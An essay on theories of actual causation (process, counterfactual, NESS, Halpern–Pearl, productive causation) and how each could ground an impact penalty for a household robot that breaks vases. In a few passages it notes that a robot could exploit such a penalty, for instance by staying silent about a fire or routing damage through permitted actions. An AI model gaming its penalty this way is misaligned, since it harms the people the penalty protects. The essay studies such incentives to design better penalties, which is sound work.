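The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2000 and 2004 that causing something by removing an obstacle is ordinary causation. His best-known example is a gun. Pulling the trigger only moves a catch out of the way of a spring, which then drives the hammer or firing pin into the cartridge. If causes had to have a physical connection to their effects, people who pulled triggers would not cause deaths. Schaffer pointed out that muscles work similarly, since a nerve signal makes a muscle contract by clearing away a protein that was blocking the contraction. A theory that excludes causation by removal would therefore exclude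 much of what people do on purpose.

A defender of the process theory could answer that the gun's catch scrapes against the part it holds back as it slides away, so an unbroken chain of contacts exists. That would be enough for a penalty that counts traces, but not for one that weights them by energy, because hardly any energy passes through the scrape. A trigger pull takes about a quarter of a joule, and a pistol bullet leaves the barrel with about 500. The weighting was meant to barely penalize negligible contacts, so it would also barely penalize the scrape that releases a fatal shot.

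Dowe counts these cases as quasi-causation, not causation, and defines them through causation that could have happened. For prevention, the definition comes to this. Action A prevented outcome B if A occurred, B did not, and there was some other event x such that

- A interacted with the process that x had started, and
- if A had not occurred, x would have caused B.

If the robot catches a falling vase, the first condition holds because its hand meets the vase. The second holds because the fall would otherwise have broken it.

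The definition is reversed for omissions. When a robot notices a kitchen fire and doesn't sound the alarm, its silence quasi-causes the damage if the fire causes the damage and the alarm would have prevented it, for example by bringing the owner with an extinguisher. The case of the missing catch needs a longer definition, because there the robot prevented something that would have prevented the injury. Each version includes a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and nothing a tracker could record at the time can replace that claim.

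Dowe argues that intuitions can't settle his dispute with Schaffer, because they vary between cases that every theory treats alike. People will say that someone caused a terrorist attack by keeping quiet about it, but hardly anyone would say that Dowe caused one by not being in the pub where he would have overheard the plot. Both are omissions, so either both are causation or neither is. Dowe also thinks that we often can't tell causation from quasi-causation in practice. For example, smoking causes heart disease, but the smoke may work by stopping some normal process that would have kept diseased cells in check.

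Hausman rejects Dowe's theory as a whole but thinks Dowe has a strong case about omissions, since our everyday belief that they are causes is shaky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies to Dowe by Schaffer. First, Dowe's theory defines causation only for the actual world, but his definition of prevention depends on what would have caused what in a situation that never arose. On Lewis's way of evaluating such counterfactuals, the conservation laws would probably fail in that situation. Second, Dowe admits that quasi-causation plays the same role as causation in explanation, inference and decisions. If so, Schaffer argued, the relation that includes both has a better claim to the name "causation" than the physical connection alone.

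A penalty designer doesn't have to decide who is right about what counts as causation. Dowe writes that the distinction between causation and quasi-causation matters only in metaphysics, and that nobody needs to draw it for practical purposes. He suggests that quasi-causation may track moral responsibility just as well as causation does. An impact penalty is a practical device, so Dowe's account gives the designer a reason to count the press and the fire.

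Leaving them out would also give the robot an incentive to stay silent about a fire. Sounding a two-watt siren for a minute uses 120 joules and staying silent uses none, so the energy-weighted penalty applies to the warning but never to the fire.

If the penalty also counts quasi-causation, the designer needs a way to weigh it, since no energy flows. The designer could use the energy the catch would have absorbed in a collision, about 1,000 joules. But that collision never happened, so the designer would have to work out what would have followed if the robot had left the catch alone.

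Omissions are also extremely numerous. In another of Dowe's examples, he fails to fly to the Antarctic to save some penguins from a shark, and by his definition that failure quasi-caused their deaths. A household robot likewise fails to prevent a great many accidents every minute. Dowe suggests that knowledge, intention and duties of care explain why we blame people for some omissions and not others. To use this in a penalty, the designer would need to list the robot's duties, and measuring energy doesn't help identify them.

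### Entropy and information

Some other quantity might track harm more closely than energy does, but the designer can't just invent a conserved quantity for the purpose. John Norton, a philosopher of physics, has warned that if artificial quantities are allowed, any process could count as causal.

Entropy looks like a natural candidate. Entropy, a measure of disorder, tends to rise in a closed system, so it isn't conserved. But it does seem to reflect what is bad about a broken vase, since the shards don't reassemble themselves.

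At a fixed temperature, however, the entropy that an action produces is roughly the heat it releases divided by the temperature. When the vase falls and its 10 joules turn into heat at 20°C (293 degrees above absolute zero), they add about 0.03 joules per degree. Running the 700-watt processor for an hour adds about 8,600. The scattering of the fragments adds almost nothing. Even if each of forty fragments could have ended up in any of 10²⁰ places, their scattering would add only 40 × k × ln(10²⁰), or about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per degree.

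Entropy improves on energy in one respect. A robot that lowers a vase gently and stores the released energy in its battery produces less entropy than one that drops it, even though the vase loses the same 10 joules either way. Otherwise, a penalty on entropy, like one on energy, just penalizes the agent for using electricity.

Information is more promising than energy as a measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two philosophers, Collier and Krajewski, who treated causation, or one kind of it, as a transfer of information. The simplest measure would be the number of bits an action writes. The false tip would then count as 1,600 bits, and forty log entries of 100 characters each would count as 32,000. An honest record of fetching a cup would therefore be penalized twenty times as heavily as lying to the police.

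A better measure is mutual information, which is how much we learn about one thing, on average, by finding out another. Suppose a robot sounds the alarm in half of all fires, chosen at random, and the house empties only when it does. If we know whether the alarm sounded, we know whether people got out, which is one bit of information. No energy needs to flow, so the robot's silence can count too. The mutual information is zero for the chalk on the cue ball if the colour of the spot makes no difference to the shot, because knowing the colour doesn't help us work out where the eight ball went.

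Counting bits still doesn't measure importance. A robot that switches a lamp on or off at random also transmits one bit to anyone who can see the lamp, so the lamp gets the same weight as the alarm.

Mutual information also depends on how the agent usually acts. If the robot never sounds the alarm in any fire, we can't learn anything about who got out from its silence. The mutual information is then zero, so a robot that lets every fire burn receives no penalty. To penalize its silence, the designer would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the robot had sounded the alarm, which it never does.

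## Can relevance be tested without counterfactuals?

Energy and information measure how much passes between the robot and the vase, but the designer needs to know which of the robot's actions mattered to the breakage. The philosopher Michael Strevens proposes a way to work this out by logic. His theory suits a process-based penalty because it starts from a web of physical connections and accepts that nearly everything belongs to it. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) imagines a sultan who dies of poison while a very large servant stands nearby. The servant's gravity slightly changes the paths of the molecules in the fatal reaction, so he is physically connected to the death, but we learn almost nothing about the death from knowing this. Strevens is willing to let a theory like Dowe's supply the web, and his own theory then picks out the parts that made a difference.

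### Removing what the outcome does not need

Strevens calls this the kairetic account, after the Greek *kairos*, a decisive point. Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), describes a good explanation as the least detailed causal story that still makes the outcome certain, or at least highly probable. To find it, we do the following:

- List true statements that, together with the laws of nature, entail the outcome.
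- Delete every statement that the entailment can do without.
- Make the remaining statements as unspecific as possible while the outcome still follows.

Deleting a statement from a description leaves open whether it is true, whereas denying it says that it is false. In another of Strevens's examples, a prince breaks a jar with a cannonball. If we delete gravity from the description, gravity could have any strength, including enough to pull the ball to the ground before it reaches the jar. The description then no longer guarantees that the jar breaks, so gravity made a difference. The ball's exact weight of two kilograms made no difference, because the description still guarantees the breaking if it says only that the ball weighs between one and ten kilograms.

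This method is easy to apply to the chalked cue ball. Say the eight ball is one metre from the pocket, and the cloth slows a rolling ball by 0.1 metres a second every second. The cue ball has the same mass as the eight ball, arrives at two metres a second in line with the pocket, and has a blue spot. Nothing else gives either ball a significant push. By the collision formula, the eight ball leaves at two metres a second, which is more than fast enough to reach the pocket. We can delete the spot, since colour does not appear in the derivation. We have to keep some information about the speed, because otherwise the cue ball might be barely moving. But a ball that leaves at speed v rolls v²/0.2 metres before it stops, so any speed above about 0.45 metres a second is enough, and we can replace the exact speed with "between 0.5 and 5 metres a second". We can then delete the camera flash too, because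 a change of one part in five billion doesn't take the speed outside that range.

When the robot knocks over the vase, we can delete its log entries, its warm motors and the air it stirred, and the breakage still follows from the remaining facts. These are roughly that the robot's elbow pushed a fragile vase hard enough to tip it off the table, that the floor was hard, and that nothing caught the vase. None of them involves a careless second robot, so the elbow still counts if one is standing by. If the robot dusts the vase before the cat knocks it down, the cat's push replaces the elbow's, and we can delete the dusting. This test gives the right answer in all three cases, while the process-based penalty and the comparison with inaction each got one wrong.

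The method also works for the heater and the missing safety catch. The room must end up below 10°C if it is freezing outside, the window is open and the heater gives off no more than a kilowatt. A heater that was off would also meet that last condition, so turning the heater on did not make the room cold. The press reaches the owner's hand only if nothing stops it, so the absence of the catch is one of the conditions for the injury, even though the robot passed no energy to the hand.

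Entailment alone would count irrelevant facts as relevant. Suppose the robot beeped earlier in the day and its elbow later hit the vase. Then it is true that the robot beeped, and also true that either it did not beep or its elbow hit the vase. Together these two statements entail that the elbow hit the vase, but the second alone does not. To exclude such derivations, Strevens requires every step to follow a link in the actual physical process. He calls this causal entailment.

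Marcellesi (2016), in *Causation and Experimentation from Philosophy to Evidence-Based Policy*, points out another gap. If the list contains the single statement "this is hexed salt", we can't delete it without losing the only information that the sample is salt. He suggests admitting a condition only if it doesn't entail a weaker one that would also work, which leaves "this is salt". He concedes that this rule also excludes any statement that joins two real causes with "and". The third step of Strevens's procedure handles the salt example without such a rule, because it lets us remove part of a statement.

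### How unspecific can the description be?

The third step can also go too far. A sonic boom can break a vase, so we could replace the statement about the elbow with "either an elbow pushed the vase or a sonic boom shook it". With suitable details, this still implies that the vase broke, but it no longer identifies what broke it.

Strevens therefore adds a requirement of cohesion. The ways the final description could come true must be neighbours in a space of possible processes, where fundamental physics determines which processes are neighbours. Slightly harder and softer pushes are neighbours, but pushes and sonic booms are not. One partial test is whether the processes' paths through the space of physical states form a connected bundle, which is necessary for cohesion but not sufficient.

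Critics find this vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* questions whether physics provides an objective basis for judging which processes are neighbours. Strevens counts aircraft wings of different materials and flexibility as neighbours. Yet he has to treat the flights of Suzy's and Billy's rocks as separate, even if the rocks have the same mass and speed and nearly the same path. Otherwise the rock that arrives too late would count as a cause. These judgements may be correct, but a programmer would need a rule for making them.

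Hartmann and Schupbach (2010), reviewing *Depth*, make a similar complaint about the whole procedure. In Strevens's account, the best explanation balances generality, cohesion and accuracy, but he offers "hints of measures, but no measures" and no rule for trading one against another. An agent has to calculate a number, so it can't settle these trade-offs by judgement as a philosopher could.

Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, accepts that explanations need some standard of similarity but calls it "hopelessly optimistic" to look for one in fundamental physics. He describes two almost identical launches of a projectile. In one, it hits a window. In the other, it misses but breaks the sound barrier, and the boom shatters the glass. Comparing how the two processes start would not reveal this difference, so the standard must apply to whole processes. Hall suggests choosing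 whichever way of sorting processes best organizes our causal knowledge. *Cohesive proportionality* (2024) defends cohesion by appealing to similarities between properties and argues that the idea is not objectionably mysterious.

Hall also doubts that causal entailment can separate a cause from a backup. In his example, neuron C fires and makes neuron E fire by way of D. Neuron A fires too and would have made E fire by way of B, but C blocks B. A's firing, the connections between the neurons, the way neurons respond to signals, and the absence of outside interference together entail that E fires. Without A's firing, the other facts do not entail this, so A passes the test for a cause even though it was only a backup.

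In 2007 Strevens excluded a similar case by requiring the listed facts to help produce the outcome in every situation that fits them. This requirement does not exclude Hall's example, because A also gives off radiation that changes the colour in which E fires, so A influences E whether or not C blocks B. If Hall is right, a bystander robot could lose points for a vase that another robot broke, provided the bystander stirred the air enough to affect how the pieces flew.

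This account replaces the counterfactual with laws and entailment. An agent could compute the result for two billiard balls, but in a kitchen it would have to establish that nothing interfered, which is a claim about everything nearby. It could approximate the entailment by running a physics simulator a thousand times, keeping the elbow's push within a range, varying everything else, and checking that the vase always breaks, but almost all of those runs would simulate situations that never happened.

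### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Lawyers face a similar problem when two people each do enough to cause the same damage. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set) for such cases in 1985. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that together suffice for the outcome, and the others in the set would not suffice without it.

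Lee and Bareinboim set out a precise version for structural causal models, in which equations fix the value of each variable from the values of others:

- A set of values is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's equation yields that outcome whatever values the remaining variables take.
- A value is a direct cause if it forms a sufficient set together with some other actual values, and those other values are not sufficient without it.
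- A value is a NESS cause if a chain of direct causes leads from it to the outcome.

The three equations for the vase and the careless second robot have the same form as those for Suzy and Billy:

- The first elbow hits = the first robot moves
- The second elbow hits = the second robot is standing by and the first robot does not move
- The vase breaks = the first elbow hits or the second elbow hits

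The first robot moves, so the first elbow hits and the second does not. The first hit is sufficient for the breakage, because the last equation gives a broken vase whether or not the second elbow hits. Removing the first hit leaves an empty set, which is not sufficient, because the vase stays whole if neither elbow hits. The hit is therefore a direct cause of the breakage. Since the first robot's movement is a direct cause of the hit, the movement is also a NESS cause of the breakage, but the second robot's standing by is not. If both elbows hit at the same moment, each hard enough to break the vase, both hits count as causes, whereas neither robot would count as a cause under a comparison with inaction.

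Both parts of this test involve cases that did not happen. To call the first hit sufficient, we must consider what the equation yields if the second elbow hits too. To show that the hit is necessary to its set, we need a case in which neither elbow hits. Every NESS cause requires a case of this second kind at each link in the chain, because if the other conditions suffice with the cause but not without it, the outcome must be absent in at least one case where the cause is absent.

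But if the first robot had kept still, the second would have broken the vase, so the case in which neither elbow hits is not what would have happened. The test therefore covers possibilities without requiring the designer to work out which of them would have come about. Unlike a counterfactual penalty, it doesn't require a choice of baseline. The designer could even leave out the equation for the second robot's behaviour without changing the verdict on the first elbow.

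Someone has to write the equations. When the cat breaks the dusted vase, the equation is "the vase breaks = the cat pushes it". Dusting fails the test because the equation leaves it out, and whoever wrote the equation left it out because they already knew that dusting doesn't matter.

A robot might learn what is relevant from actual cases alone. Suppose it has seen many vases, some dusted and some not, and every vase that a cat pushed broke while all the others stayed whole. The robot can conclude that dusting is redundant without considering how any particular vase would have fared under different treatment. De Souter (2025), in *A reductive INUS theory of causation*, describes a family of theories that define causation by such regularities, once everything redundant has been removed. Researchers in political science and other fields use related methods to find causes in data. The approach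 works less well for unprecedented damage, which a general penalty is supposed to catch, because there are no earlier cases to compare.

The NESS test also counts switches as causes. For example, a lever might send a boxed vase down either a left or a right chute, each ending at a stone floor. If the robot sets the lever to the left, the vase goes down the left chute and breaks, so each step is a direct cause of the next. Lee and Bareinboim regard such results as mistakes, because the lever only changes the route to an inevitable outcome. For a penalty, the mistake may be harmless. Leaving the lever set to the right is also a NESS cause of the breakage, through the other chute, so both options receive the same penalty. The result distorts the robot's choice only if the designer exempts inaction from the penalty.

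An agent can apply the test if it has the equations and they have few inputs. A brute-force search grows quickly with the number of inputs, because each of the other inputs can be fixed at its actual value or left open and tried at both 0 and 1. With 20 other inputs, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Most equations about household objects would have far fewer inputs, so getting correct equations is probably harder than running the search.

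### Leaving the facts open

The philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have developed several definitions of causation meant to avoid counterfactuals. Andreas and Günther (2022) base their analysis on removing information. In their 2025 version, called factual difference-making, we remove just enough information to leave open whether the cause and the effect occurred. Then we suppose that the cause occurred and check whether the effect follows.

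For the vase, we set aside the facts that the first elbow hit and that the vase broke, but keep the fact that the second elbow did not hit. The last of the three equations then no longer settles whether the vase broke. When we add back that the first elbow hit, it follows that the vase broke, so the hit is a cause, and we have shown this without supposing that the first elbow missed.

Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, proved that avoiding this supposition does not change the result. He showed that the 2025 definition always agrees with one that Andreas and Günther published in 2024 as a regularity theory. He then wrote a counterfactual version, in which we suppose that the cause did *not* occur and check that the effect does not follow, and proved that it always agrees with both.

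Let K be the facts and equations we keep. The central step of the proof shows that K alone does not entail the effect exactly when K and the absence of the cause together do not entail it. We already know that K and the cause together entail the effect. If K and the absence of the cause also entailed it, the effect would follow either way, so K alone would entail it. Conversely, if K alone entails the effect, it still does when we add that the cause was absent.

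Beckers considers the reply that two definitions can agree on every case and still differ about what is fundamental. He accepts this in general, but notes that Andreas and Günther argued for their approach mainly by citing its verdicts. The reply is even less useful to a penalty designer, because the agent receives only a number and would behave identically under either definition. The proof covers the definitions of Andreas and Günther, not every possible test of relevance.

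Their recent definitions also depend on norms. To show that the first robot's *movement* caused the breakage, we have to forget that the second robot was standing by. Otherwise we could infer that the first robot had moved from the fact that the second robot's elbow did not hit the vase. The definitions allow us to forget such a fact only if it is more "deviant" than its opposite, for example because it violates a moral norm, and being ready to break a vase counts as deviant.

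Beckers gives an example with the same causal structure but a different norm. A trainee surgeon saves a patient while a supervisor stands by, ready to operate if the trainee loses her nerve. The supervisor is doing what he should, so we must take his presence into account, and the definitions imply that the trainee did not cause the patient's survival. By the same reasoning, a robot that cut down a tree would not have caused its fall if a gardener was standing by, under contract to cut it down if the robot did not. To compute the penalty, the agent would need both the equations and a judgement about which state of each relevant variable is normal.

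### Choosing the outcomes

All of these tests start with a named outcome, such as "the vase is broken". A general impact penalty has no named outcome, because it is meant to penalize damage that nobody thought to name.

If the designer tested the robot's relevance to every fact about the house, trivial connections would count again, because those facts include the exact path of every fragment of the broken vase. Strevens notes that almost any physical influence makes a difference to an outcome described in that much detail. Dusting the vase might shift it slightly and send one fragment a millimetre further, so the dusting would count as relevant.

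Coarser descriptions avoid this problem but don't solve the problem of the log. The robot's movements really are relevant to every log entry, so if the broken vase counts as one outcome, a tally of relevant outcomes still favors the quick fetch, because its log is shorter. The tests can show that the robot made a difference to an outcome, but not that anyone cares about that outcome. Strevens holds that causal claims pick out what is relevant to the large-scale events that people care about, but he takes those events as given.

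The penalty works well if the designer does name the outcomes. With a list of breakable household objects, any λ above 1 again protects the vase, and air currents no longer count, because the vase stays whole with or without them. But the designer is then back to listing possible damage in advance.

### Listing what is allowed

It may be easier to list acceptable changes and penalize all others. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner suggested this approach and called it whitelisting. *Worrying about the Vase*, which he wrote under the pseudonym TurnTrout, presents it as an impact measure that is easy to train.

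The list contains permitted changes from one kind of object to another. It might include "dirty plate to clean plate" but not "vase to shards", so a robot that broke a vase would lose points even if nobody had thought about vases. The designer could also permit log entries. The agent could learn the list from examples of acceptable behaviour. It would need to recognize objects and notice when they change, which is much easier than deriving a breakage from the laws of physics.

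Here, human values replace the counterfactual as the test of relevance. Nothing in physics makes cracking an egg into a pan acceptable and cracking a vase unacceptable. Painting a wall can also be welcome in one place and damage in another. Learning from examples doesn't avoid the issue, because the agent has to generalize. Ten colours of paint allow 90 changes from one colour to another, and demonstrations are unlikely to include them all. A robot that concludes that any colour change is acceptable might also turn a red warning light green.

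A list of object types misses some harms altogether. If the robot drops the owner's keys down a well, they are still keys.

Whitelisting doesn't test relevance either. If the robot is penalized for every unlisted change, no matter who causes it, it becomes clingy and guards the vase against the cat. If it is penalized only for traces of its own actions, the broken vase still counts as a trace of the dusting. The designer could instead count only changes that happen at the moment the robot acts, but then delayed damage is not penalized. A robot could put a vase on a conveyor belt that will carry it to destruction a few seconds later, and the only change counted would be from "vase beside belt" to "vase on belt".

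Removing that change from the list would protect the vase. But in a vase factory, the belt may carry vases to the next stage of production, and loading it may be the robot's job. Whoever writes the list therefore has to know where each belt leads and change the list with the task, so a good list already contains the causal knowledge it was meant to replace.

Whitelisting and the NESS test could each supply what the other lacks, with the list identifying the outcomes that count and the test determining whether the robot's action was relevant to them. The robot would then lose points for hitting the vase or for putting it on the dangerous belt, but not for dusting it. In the factory, it could load the belt without penalty as long as the later stages of production were on the list. Nobody appears to have built this combination.

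It would still fail where the equations are incomplete. A household would permit opening a window, watering a plant or sending a message, but each can lead to damage by routes too complicated to model. An agent trying to avoid the penalty would have a reason to use those routes, and a more capable agent would find more of them. In *Worrying about the Vase*, Turner is fairly confident that whitelisting can contribute to AI safety in the short to medium term, but doubts it will remain reliable as systems become more powerful.

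## Does repairing the penalty bring counterfactuals back?

A process-based penalty was appealing partly because a designer could calculate it from what happens, without any claim about what would have happened otherwise. If the repairs need such claims, the penalty loses that advantage. But it had the advantage only if theories of causal processes did without counterfactuals in the first place.

### Counterfactuals in the mark theory

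Salmon's original theory used counterfactuals. Some of its clauses describe how a process would have behaved without an encounter, and Hitchcock finds another counterfactual in the definition of a causal process, which requires that the process be capable of transmitting a mark, even if it never carries one.

Salmon thought these counterfactuals were harmless because experiments can test them. We can find out whether a baseball would carry a scuff by scuffing one and throwing it.

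Froeyman argues that Salmon's mark theory is only a counterfactual theory of causation. In his view, a process is causal only because it can take part in causal interactions. The mark test just helps people recognize such processes, so interaction must be the basic notion. Salmon defines an interaction by what the two processes would have done if they had not met. When two billiard balls collide, for example, the collision is an interaction because the balls would otherwise have rolled on as before. Froeyman finds nothing else in the definition that links the cause to the effect.

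If he is right, a penalty based on marks would have the same problem with backups that production was supposed to solve. Suppose a second robot would have struck the vase with its elbow at the same instant and in exactly the same way if the first robot's elbow had missed. The vase would have changed in the same way without the first elbow. By Salmon's definition, the first elbow therefore did not interact with the vase, so the broken vase is not a trace of what the first robot did.

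### Are conserved quantities any better?

Froeyman thinks Dowe's theory amounts to Fair's theory of energy transfer, but he does not claim that it is counterfactual. Hitchcock's example of two crossing light pulses shows how conserved quantities can replace a counterfactual. Both pulses change position as they cross, but they don't interact. The mark theory can disregard the change only because the positions would have changed anyway. Dowe's definition doesn't need this counterfactual, because position is not a conserved quantity, and a conserved quantity doesn't change by itself.

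Hitchcock objects that this reasoning may be circular. Conserved quantities are defined by their behaviour in a closed system, which seems to be a system with no causal interactions with anything outside it. But Dowe defines causal interactions as exchanges of conserved quantities. We can't drop the restriction to closed systems, because a charged metal plate loses its charge when someone touches it.

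The restriction also seems to bring counterfactuals back. No real kitchen is closed, so a law about closed systems describes what the kitchen's total energy would do if nothing crossed its walls.

Dowe answered the charge of circularity in *The Conserved Quantity Theory Defended* (2000) by saying that he meant his theory as an empirical analysis of what causation is in our world, not as a definition of the concept. Choi took the threat more seriously in *The Conserved Quantity Theory of Causation and Closed Systems* (2003) and proposed a way to state conservation laws without mentioning causation. Hitchcock argued in *Problems for the Conserved Quantity Theory* (2009) that the theory is still circular and that it fails to give conserved quantities a distinct role.

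A penalty designer can avoid counterfactuals more easily than a philosopher can, because the designer needs only a workable rule, not an analysis of causation. Physicists can state conservation of charge locally: the charge in any region changes by exactly as much as flows in or out through its surface. This version doesn't mention closed systems, interactions or other possible histories, and a tracker with accurate enough meters could apply it.

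The remaining case is the shadow on the charged plate. The mark theory classifies it correctly by using the counterfactual that if someone changed the charge at one spot, the change would not travel with the shadow. Salmon had given up marks, so he needed another rule. He pointed out that when two processes carrying the same conserved quantity overlap, their amounts add up. For example, when a bullet strikes the bob of a pendulum, the momentum in the region where they meet is the sum of their momenta. Salmon based his test for whether the shadow carries charge on this rule. The test needs only readings taken before, during and after the shadow passes, although his statement that the plate's charge is there regardless of the shadow sounds like a counterfactual.

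A designer can probably trace conserved quantities without counterfactuals. But tracing them establishes only a connection, so the designer still has to repair the penalty to account for relevance.

### Adding statistical relevance

Salmon's own repair was to require statistical relevance as well as a connecting process. In symbols, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B, given background conditions A, if

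P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A and not C).

Suppose nine out of ten vases break when a cat pushes them off a shelf, whether or not anyone has dusted them. The probability of breaking is then 0.9 in both cases, so dusting is irrelevant to the breakage, even though an unbroken chain of processes connects the two. A designer can find this out from records of actual vases alone.

The repair is still closely related to a counterfactual. Salmon says that if B happened, and B never happens under conditions A without C, then B would not have happened without C. He calls this counterfactual a limiting case of statistical relevance. He had no objection to counterfactuals that controlled experiments can test, but he objected to those that philosophers evaluate by comparing intuitions about which possible worlds are closest to ours.

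One of Salmon's own examples shows that his requirements have trouble with backup causes. A baseball is on course to break a window, but a stray bullet shatters the glass just before the ball arrives. Salmon uses the example to show why processes matter, since the ball never touches the glass and so plays no part in the explanation. But his other requirement, statistical relevance, excludes the bullet, because the window was certain to break with or without it, so neither the ball nor the bullet explains the broken window.

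In the same way, the robot's elbow is statistically irrelevant to the broken vase if a careless second robot is sure to break it otherwise. Salmon wants the background conditions to include every other factor that is relevant to the outcome. The second robot clearly is relevant, so a designer who follows Salmon can't get the right answer by leaving it out. The designer could instead describe the outcome more precisely, as the vase breaking at that exact moment. The elbow then becomes relevant, but so do many trivial influences on the timing.

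### Interventions

Woodward asks what would happen if someone changed one factor and nothing else that matters, a change he calls an intervention. Wiping the blue spot off the cue ball without disturbing the ball would be an intervention. The eight ball would still go in, so the spot is irrelevant. Playing the shot with an unchalked cue would not be a proper intervention, because the tip might slip and change the ball's speed.

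Structural causal models make this idea exact. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a constant and leave all the other equations alone (Halpern and Pass, 2025, *Causality Without Causal Models*). Suppose X = U + Y, with U at 2 and Y at 3, so X is 5. If we intervene to set X to 7, we calculate everything that depends on X from 7, while U and Y stay as they were.

A single intervention still gives the wrong answer about the elbow. If we set the robot's movement to 0, the second robot's elbow hits the vase and breaks it. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the best-known solution, which holds some of the facts fixed. In its current version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome under these conditions:

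- X = x and the outcome both occurred.
- If we hold some set of other variables (possibly none) at their actual values and change X, the outcome does not occur.
- If the cause consists of several variables together, no smaller part of it meets the previous condition.

The second robot's elbow did not in fact hit the vase, so we hold that fact fixed and imagine that the first robot keeps still. Now neither elbow hits the vase and it stays whole, so the first robot's movement was a cause. This case is odd because the second robot stands ready with nothing in its way, and it still misses. Nobody would predict a miss if the first robot really had kept still.

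Halpern and Pass show that the definition doesn't depend on structural equations. It can be used in any framework that defines counterfactuals, but not in one without them.

### A lever that makes no difference

Like the NESS test, the Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly counts switches as causes. Lee and Bareinboim use the example of a switch that sends current through one of two circuits, either of which turns on the same light. The lever that sends a boxed vase down one of two chutes works in the same way:

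- The box goes down the left chute = the lever is set to the left
- The box goes down the right chute = the lever is not set to the left
- The vase breaks = the box goes down the left chute or the right chute

The robot sets the lever to the left and the vase breaks. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, we may hold fixed that the right chute was empty and then move the lever to the right. The box is now in neither chute, which could not happen while the machine is working normally. The vase therefore survives, and the lever setting counts as a cause.

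*A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, by Beckers and Vennekens, also belongs to the counterfactual tradition, but it defines production as well as dependence. As Lee and Bareinboim present the definition, X = x must be a NESS cause of the outcome, and there must be some other value of X that would not have been. This excludes the lever as a cause, because setting it to the right would have broken the vase through the other chute. Unfortunately, it also excludes the robot's elbow. If the robot had kept still, it would have left the way clear for the second elbow, so keeping still would also have been a NESS cause of the breakage.

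Beckers later proposed a counterfactual NESS definition, or CNESS, which makes the comparison only along the path actually followed. Keeping still would not have broken the vase through the first robot's elbow, so the robot's movement is a cause again. But so is the lever, because setting it to the right would not have broken the vase through the left chute.

The table gives the verdicts that Lee and Bareinboim report, applied to these examples. The last row is their own definition.

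| Definition | Robot's movement, with a second robot standing by | Lever setting | Two elbows that hit at the same moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive answer | cause | not a cause | both causes |
| Halpern–Pearl | cause | cause | causes (in the current version, only together) |
| Beckers–Vennekens | not a cause | not a cause | both causes |
| CNESS | cause | cause | both causes |
| Productive actual causation | cause | not a cause | both causes |

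### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim's definition applies to causes that consist of a single variable. Suppose X actually has the value x and the outcome Y has the value y. To show that X = x caused Y = y, we have to find another value x′ for X and, if necessary, a set W of other variables to which we give values w′. W may include only variables that would keep their actual values if X alone changed to x′. The new values w′ don't have to be the actual ones. The following must then hold:

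- C1 (dependence): changing X to x′ and W to w′ changes Y. No smaller group of these variables could change Y, even if we gave the members of W different values.
- C2 (production): a path of arrows leads from X to Y without passing through W. Every variable between X and Y on this path changes its value under the changes in C1, and each is itself a cause of Y = y by this same definition, with the same W and w′.
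- C3 (asymmetry): if X had been x′, then X = x′ would not have met C1 and C2 for the outcome Y = y.

In the example with the second robot, setting the first robot's movement to 0 changes whether each elbow hits. It doesn't change whether the second robot is standing by, so that variable can go into W. If x′ means that the first robot keeps still and w′ means that the second robot is not there, the vase stays whole. Either robot would break the vase without the other, so both changes are needed and C1 holds.

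For C2, the path runs from the robot's movement through its elbow to the vase. If the robot keeps still, its elbow doesn't hit the vase, so that variable changes, and the same test shows that the elbow's hit was a cause. For C3, if the robot had kept still and the second robot had broken the vase, the stillness would count as a cause only if making the first robot move could save the vase. But whenever the first robot moves, its elbow hits the vase, so C3 holds too, and the robot's movement caused the breakage.

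The second robot's standing by did not cause the vase to break. The breakage would depend on it if the first robot's elbow had missed. But the path from the second robot to the vase runs through the second robot's elbow. That elbow did not hit the vase in the actual case, and it would not hit if the first elbow missed and the second robot were not standing by. C2 fails because the elbow's behavior is the same in both cases.

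With the lever, moving it to the right changes both chutes, so neither can go into W. The vase breaks anyway and C1 fails.

Unlike a count of traces, this definition doesn't always treat an event as a cause of everything further along a causal chain. In an example that Lee and Bareinboim discuss, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder did not cause the survival, since the hiker would have survived without it.

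C1 and C3 are both explicitly counterfactual. C1 concerns what would follow from changes that nobody made, and C3 concerns the dependencies that would have held in a situation that never arose. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) starts from something closer to production, the contributions that actions make in systems with continuous change, but it also verifies those contributions with a modified test of whether the outcome would have occurred but for the cause.

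### When the backup stands down

The definition gives a less welcome answer if the second robot watches the first and moves only if the first does not. In Lee and Bareinboim's model, preventing the first robot from moving changes every other variable except the breakage: the second robot moves, its elbow hits the vase, and the first robot's elbow doesn't. That leaves no variable to put into W, and the vase breaks anyway. C1 therefore fails, so the first robot did not cause the breakage. The equations now have the same structure as those for the lever.

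This is a serious problem for a penalty, because a backup that steps in only when needed is the usual kind, and backups were the main reason to prefer production. Lee and Bareinboim suggest two remedies:

- The modeller can record who broke the vase. The possible outcomes are then "broken by the first robot", "broken by the second robot" and "whole". If the first robot keeps still, the outcome changes, so its movement is a cause of the outcome that occurred.
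- The modeller can treat the second robot's standing down as a free decision, remove the arrow that leads to it from the first robot, and allow it into W. This follows a legal doctrine under which someone else's voluntary act breaks a causal chain.

Either remedy works, but the modeller has to choose one. The legal remedy also requires the modeller to decide whether a programmed response is a voluntary act.

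In another of Lee and Bareinboim's examples, who counts as a cause also depends on how detailed the model is. Alice and Bob each send a file to a server, and Alice's arrives first. If the server keeps only the first version, Alice caused the result. If it keeps only the last, Bob did, and if it merges the two, both did. But if the model records only that some file was saved, both count as causes whichever rule the server follows.

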